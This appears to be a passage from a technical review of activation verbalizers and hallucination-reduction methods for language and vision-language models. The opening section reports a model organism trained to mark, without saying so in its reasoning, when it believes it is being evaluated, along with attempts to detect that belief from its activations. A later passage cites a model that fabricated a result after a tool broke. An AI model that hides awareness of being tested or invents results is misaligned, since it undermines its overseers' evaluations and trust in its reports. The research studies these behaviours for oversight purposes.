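Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model that signals when it recognises a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of tests from its written reasoning. The sign then served as the known answer to whether the model took each prompt to be a test.

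When the instructions identified the model as one of this family, it used the sign in 99.7 per cent of its answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions. Adding that this was not an evaluation reduced the share to 0.1 per cent. But the sign was rare on tests with harmful requests, where the original model had often written that someone might be testing its intentions. The sign therefore mainly shows that the model has recognised an exam-style question.

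Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using methods built on the original model. They asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The best of 18 ways of reading its answer had a median AUROC of 0.63 across four sets of prompts, while the same model without oracle training reached 0.58 at best. The best simple classifier reached 0.66, and a method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best versions after seeing the results.

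The study did not test an NLA, so it doesn't directly contradict the results for Claude. It also set the harder task of distinguishing individual prompts within the same collection. A method can show that tests arouse more suspicion than ordinary use on average and still be nearly useless for deciding whether the model suspected a test in one transcript. Low scores could also mean that the model had not yet recognised the test at the tokens the researchers used.

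### An order of checks

For a description with too many claims to verify, the cheapest checks come first:

1. Compare the checkable claims with the source, and trust the rest less if many of them fail.
2. Look for the remaining claims in descriptions of other signals and of an empty input. Set aside any that appear there just as often.
3. Run the describer about ten times on the same signal and, for a verbalizer, on neighbouring tokens. Treat claims that don't recur as open questions.
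4. If the possible answers are known, score each of them, and score the same list on a signal for which none is true.
5. If a question prompted the claim, reword the question without the suggested answer.
6. Before acting on a claim about what a model believes, change the condition that should produce the belief. Check the model's behaviour as well as the new descriptions.

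## Making a describer rely more on its signal

Developers can also change how the describer chooses words, what input it receives or how it trains. Most of these changes have a drawback, usually that the describer loses some details it would otherwise have got right.

### Comparing each word with and without the picture

Visual contrastive decoding changes only how a trained model chooses its words. At each step the model scores every possible next word twice, once with the real picture and once with a copy covered in random noise. The scores are *logits*, which the model converts into probabilities. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) combines them like this:

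score = (1 + α) × logit with the clear picture − α × logit with the noisy picture

The weight α sets the strength of the contrast and is often 1. If the noisy picture tells the model nothing, the effect on the odds of a claim is:

new odds = odds with picture × (odds with picture / odds without picture)^α

In the earlier example of the laid table, the odds of a fork were 2.33 before the captioner looked at the photograph and 1.17 afterwards. With α = 1, the new odds are 1.17 × 1.17 / 2.33 = 0.58, a probability of 0.37, so the captioner leaves the fork out.

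It might seem that this subtracts the language prior, but it doesn't. The odds with the picture are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which the evidence multiplies them. Substituting this gives:

new odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1 + α)

With α = 1, the contrast counts the prior once and the evidence twice, so it overcorrects if the captioner had already weighed the evidence correctly. Of 100 photographs like this one, about 54 contain a fork, so a captioner that never mentions a fork avoids 46 false mentions but omits 54 real forks. The contrast can also raise a probability too far. In the earlier example of a finding that 10 per cent of patients have, an X-ray that triples the odds should raise the probability to 25 per cent, but counting that evidence twice raises it to 50 per cent.

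Counting the picture's evidence twice is right for a model that gives it half the weight it should. Such a captioner would lower the odds of a fork from 2.33 to 1.65 instead of 1.17, and a contrast of weight 1 would correct them to 1.17. The best α therefore depends on how much a model underuses its pictures, which may vary from one question to the next.

The subtraction can also promote absurd words, because a word that is very unlikely with the clear picture may be even less likely with the noisy one. The method therefore discards every word whose probability with the clear picture is less than β times that of the most likely word. If β is 0.1 and the most likely word has a probability of 60 per cent, only words with a probability of at least 6 per cent remain.

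### Where the gains come from

Two studies of contrastive decoding on the same model, LLaVA-1.5, found opposite effects. Xiao and colleagues found that it lowered the share of captions naming an absent object from 48.3 to 45.5 per cent, compared with always choosing the most likely word. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues found that it raised the share from 47.2 to 53.8 per cent.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the contrast separately from the filter that discards unlikely words. The table shows the percentage of captions that named an absent object.

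| How the model chooses words | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with filter and contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with filter only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Always the likeliest word | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The filter helped because it made sampling more like choosing the most likely word, and adding the contrast undid some or all of the improvement. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA's rate was 51.4 per cent, lower than with the real contrast. *Beyond Logits* (2026) argues that the filter also pushes text towards common, conventional wording, even though the method is meant to weaken the language prior.

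On POPE's yes-or-no questions, the contrast should make "yes" less likely when the object is absent. Bendre and colleagues examined 257 questions to which LLaVA had wrongly answered "yes" and found that the contrast made "yes" more likely in 96.5 per cent of them. The log-odds of "yes" rose by 3.32 on average, nearly as much as the 3.60 for correct "yes" answers. The noise had apparently made the model less inclined to say "yes" whether or not the object was present, so the second run did not isolate the language prior. Adding the best constant to the log-odds of every question gave an accuracy of 86.9 per cent, compared with 85.5 per cent for the unaltered model, and beat all three contrastive methods in the study. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already argued that the gains from contrastive methods on POPE are misleading.

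A different second run can work better. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) left out the filter and had LLaVA-1.5 choose which of five objects was in a picture. The model was right 71.1 per cent of the time without any contrast.

| Method | Change in the second run | Correct, α = 1 | Correct, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | Noise covers the picture | 69.2% | 63.3% |
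| Instruction contrastive decoding | The prompt contains a misleading instruction | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | The model keeps only the least useful parts of the picture | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | The method alters visual features selected by attention | 83.1% | 87.2% |

A contrast favours the right object only if the change in the second run lowers that object's score more than the scores of the wrong ones. On average across the options, noise did this in 41.6 per cent of questions and AvisC in 98.3 per cent. A larger α amplifies the adjustment whether it favours the right object or a wrong one. Chen and colleagues tested four models, all now several years old. AvisC improved accuracy for all four, but the misleading instruction lowered InstructBLIP-13B's accuracy from 21.8 to 12.8 per cent, so a developer has to test a contrast on each model.

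### Information that is present but suppressed

All of these methods assume that the model extracts information from the picture but fails to use it. Xiao and colleagues argue that the visual information survives in the network but the language prior suppresses it. They tracked the ranking of candidate words from layer to layer and found that it fluctuated for ordinary pictures but stayed steady for a plain block of colour. This shows that the picture affects the middle layers, but not that it contributes the correct answer.

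Bendre and colleagues have more direct evidence. From the eighth layer of LLaVA onwards, a simple classifier could tell fairly reliably whether the object in the question was present. Much of this information survived in the second run, where classifiers still detected the object with an AUROC of 0.78 when noise covered the picture and 0.94 when the prompt was misleading. Subtracting the second run therefore removes part of the evidence the method is supposed to strengthen.

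Xiao and colleagues' method pastes an incongruous object into the background, such as a fire truck in an underwater scene. It penalises words that remain likely when the model is given the altered picture and rewards words supported by visual features that the alteration left unchanged. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 48.3 to 40.4 per cent, and accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 80.1 to 84.7 per cent. Neither score measures whether the captions also omitted more of the objects that were present.

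No published study appears to have tried contrastive decoding on an activation verbalizer. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest. It contrasts a fine-tuned language model with its original version to recover what it learned from fine-tuning. For a verbalizer, the contrast could be between a run on the actual activation and a run on the average activation. That should reduce general habits, such as using "book" in so many descriptions. It would probably not remove invented details that fit the topic. The false title "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" is far more likely with an activation from a text about Korean history than with an average one, so the contrast would raise its score.

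### Stronger and wider inputs

Bauer and colleagues doubled the strength of the activation added at an activation oracle's placeholder. The oracle's score for avoiding hallucination rose from 79 to 85 per cent, although its overall benchmark score rose only slightly. They suggest the change may help because language models tend to give all tokens similar weight, while a verbalizer's whole answer may depend on one token. They are less certain of this change than of their others. Replacing the vector at the placeholder, as natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do, worked worse in every run on Qwen3-8B, but they did not compare the two methods systematically.

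A verbalizer can also receive activations from several layers, since one layer may lack information that another holds. Bauer and colleagues found that moving from layer 18 to layer 22 raised the benchmark score by 0.025 and that using layers 21 to 25 together raised it by 0.05. The extra input makes training slower. Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA 28 layers at once. It was better than the ordinary NLA at naming concepts they had added at an early layer, and at finding six secret words that the ordinary NLA read more reliably from early layers. On the other tests, it did about as well or better.

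Bauer and colleagues found that adding more token positions also reduces hallucination, but the verbalizer can then recover more of the text. When they asked why a model was about to revise its reasoning, an oracle with 20 positions only matched Qwen3-8B answering from the full text, and it needed 50 to do better. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on 12 consecutive positions, and its descriptions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens of the source on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. Accurate quotations lower the rate of false claims, but an auditor learns nothing from them that isn't already in the text. They also make the reconstruction easier. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. Bazzani and Mossing saw no major harm from this on their other tests.

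Averaging the activations in a window takes less compute to cover many positions, but it helps only if the information is spread across the window. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B made up a result because a tool was broken. Descriptions mentioned the fabrication more often as the window grew, until the window extended beyond the fabricated passage. Secret words, which the NLA mentioned mostly at the start of the reply, became harder to find with every increase in window size.

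### Training on better and worse descriptions

Better training texts remove some unsupported claims at the source, as with the cleaned radiology reports and the replacement for LatentQA. Preference training instead gives the describer two descriptions of the same signal, one better than the other. Its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises this loss:

loss = − log σ( k × [ log (p(better) / p₀(better)) − log (p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

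Here p is the probability that the describer gives a description, p₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy made before this training, k is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the describer favours the better description more than the frozen copy did.

Suppose a photograph contains no fork, and the two captions are "a plate with a knife" and "a plate with a knife and a fork". As with the radiology reports, the training acts mainly on the difference between the captions, which is the fork. But if the better caption is always the one without a fork, the captioner can just learn to mention forks less often. The training set also needs photographs with a fork, where the better caption mentions it.

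Sun, Atarashi and colleagues note that training image describers on human or machine feedback can effectively reduce hallucination, but that the feedback is often expensive to collect. Strong preference training can also make other parts of a description worse, as it did in one of Banerjee and colleagues' radiology generators.

In *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025) changed the training loss without collecting preferences. Vision-language models normally learn to predict only the answer to a question about a picture. Zhou and colleagues also trained them to predict the question. The question "What colour is the bus?" is hard to predict without seeing the bus, whereas the answer "red" may be easy to guess from the question. They excluded stock phrases, which a model can predict without the picture.

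The researchers measured the effect as the difference between the log-probability of the correct answer given the real picture and its log-probability given random noise. This difference grew by 9 per cent, so the model's answers depended more on the picture. The share of captions that named an absent object fell by 2.2 percentage points, and the share of named objects that were absent fell by 1.7 points. The method needed no extra data and little extra computing, but some scores on general questions fell slightly.

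### Writing out the text before answering

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) applied preference training to activations with a method called AVPO. A model called the inverter receives the activation of a text's last token and, without being given a question, writes out the text as well as it can. A separate model then answers questions using only what the inverter wrote. A reader can inspect that text to see whether an answer has any basis in it.

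The inverter first learns to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. For each activation it then writes eight versions, and a program selects better and worse ones for preference training using this score:

score = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × overlap of names and numbers

On six kinds of text, AVPO beat the best earlier verbalizer by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about gist and 9.3 points on questions about detail, which another model answered from the reconstructed text. In a smaller comparison, further training on only the better versions barely helped, so the gain came from contrasting them with the worse ones. Part of the gain may reflect the choice of judge, since Qwen3-32B produced both the training scores and the test scores.

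The texts also became repetitive. When Qwen3-4B inverted Llama 3.1's activations, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5 to 36.6 per cent. It reached 55.5 per cent when Mistral Small decoded its own activations. Different activations still produced different texts, so the inverter was not giving one stock answer.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on one-sentence summaries of 250 patients' notes, a kind of text that was not in its training data.

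| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier verbalizers | 1–9% | 87–99% | 32–39% | 99–100% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO after preference training | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| Answering without any text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO invented far fewer names, mostly because it gave far fewer names overall. The names it did give were right about 23 per cent of the time, compared with at most 9 per cent for the earlier verbalizers. The preference training raised the score for its account of the patient's main complaint from 0.38 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it removed other information. Before this training, the reconstructed text nearly always revealed the patient's sex. Afterwards, answers about the patient's sex were no better than those given without any text.

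AVPO is designed for text inversion, so it always trains the inverter to reconstruct the text that the target model read. This training doesn't reward the inverter for reporting something the activation contains but the text doesn't, such as the rhyme that Claude had planned.

### Rewarding claims that a judge can confirm

Bazzani and Mossing kept the reconstruction reward and added one for factual accuracy. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the source text and four continuations that the target model might write, then scores each description from 1 to 9. Specific, correct claims raise the score most, false claims lower it most, and claims the judge can't check don't affect it. This reward is weighted to account for about half of the variation in the total reward.

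Using the factual reward throughout training made false claims rarer but the descriptions vague. For example, one text announced an event run by a Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the factual reward wrote "likely university setting".

The judge's instructions gave almost no credit for vague statements, but a vague statement can still score higher on average than a specific guess. Suppose a guess at the university is right a quarter of the time, and the description scores 9 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong. The average is 3, so a vague description that scores 4 does better. If the activation doesn't contain the university's name, "likely university setting" may be the most specific description that is still truthful. Vagueness becomes a fault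 when the verbalizer also stops reporting details that the activation does contain.

Bazzani and Mossing got better results by applying the reward only for the last 50 of 550 training steps. A judge's rating of vagueness then rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. As mentioned earlier, this short phase made claims about the text more accurate but led to fewer reports of added concepts.

Bauer and colleagues had less success with rewards for activation oracles. In their post *Building Better Activation Oracles*, they tried to use preference training to make answers less vague and less often false. The oracles often collapsed into giving nearly the same output every time, and the judge could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

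### Fewer false claims by saying less

A describer can lower its rate of false claims without reading its signal any better. In this invented example, two report generators each make 60 claims about patients who have 50 findings in total. Generator B fills most of its reports with statements such as "the lungs are visible".

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Specific claims | 60 | 10 |
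| False claims | 20 | 1 |
| Share of all claims that are false | 33% | 2% |
| Share of specific claims that are false | 33% | 10% |
| Real findings reported | 40 | 9 |
| Real findings missed | 10 | 41 |

Generator B produces 19 fewer false alarms than the other generator, but a doctor who relied on it would miss 41 of the 50 findings, which is 31 more. Choosing it would make sense only if a missed finding did less than about 60% as much harm as a false alarm.

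Sun, Atarashi and colleagues measured this trade-off in captions. They trained a small classifier to flag false words using the difference between LLaVA-1.5's internal states with and without the picture. Their program then deleted every sentence in which the classifier judged less than a set share of the words accurate.

| Threshold | Captions with an absent object | Objects present that the caption mentions | Words per caption |
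|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 47.2% | 79.5% | 88.9 |
| 0.5 | 34.0% | 73.8% | 76.6 |
| 0.6 | 28.8% | 70.6% | 70.0 |
| 0.7 | 22.2% | 66.3% | 62.6 |
| 0.8 | 16.2% | 61.1% | 54.5 |

At the strictest threshold, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell by about two thirds, but the captions also mentioned about a quarter fewer of the objects that were in it. Shorter captions alone would have produced some of this improvement, especially since errors are more common towards the end of a caption. A comparison with ordinary captions cut to 55 words would show how much the classifier contributes.

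Two methods are easiest to compare when both are set to mention the same share of what is present, so that neither scores better by leaving things out. An evaluator also needs to measure specificity, since "an animal" and "a brown dog" may both count as mentioning the dog. Flow-NLA came fairly close to passing such a comparison, because it made fewer false claims and its descriptions stayed about as useful for classifying texts.

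Omissions are harder to count for an activation verbalizer, because nobody has a complete list of what an activation contains. Researchers can instead plant something known, such as a secret word or an added concept, and count how often the descriptions omit it. Bazzani and Mossing could detect the downside of their factual reward only because they had added the concepts themselves.
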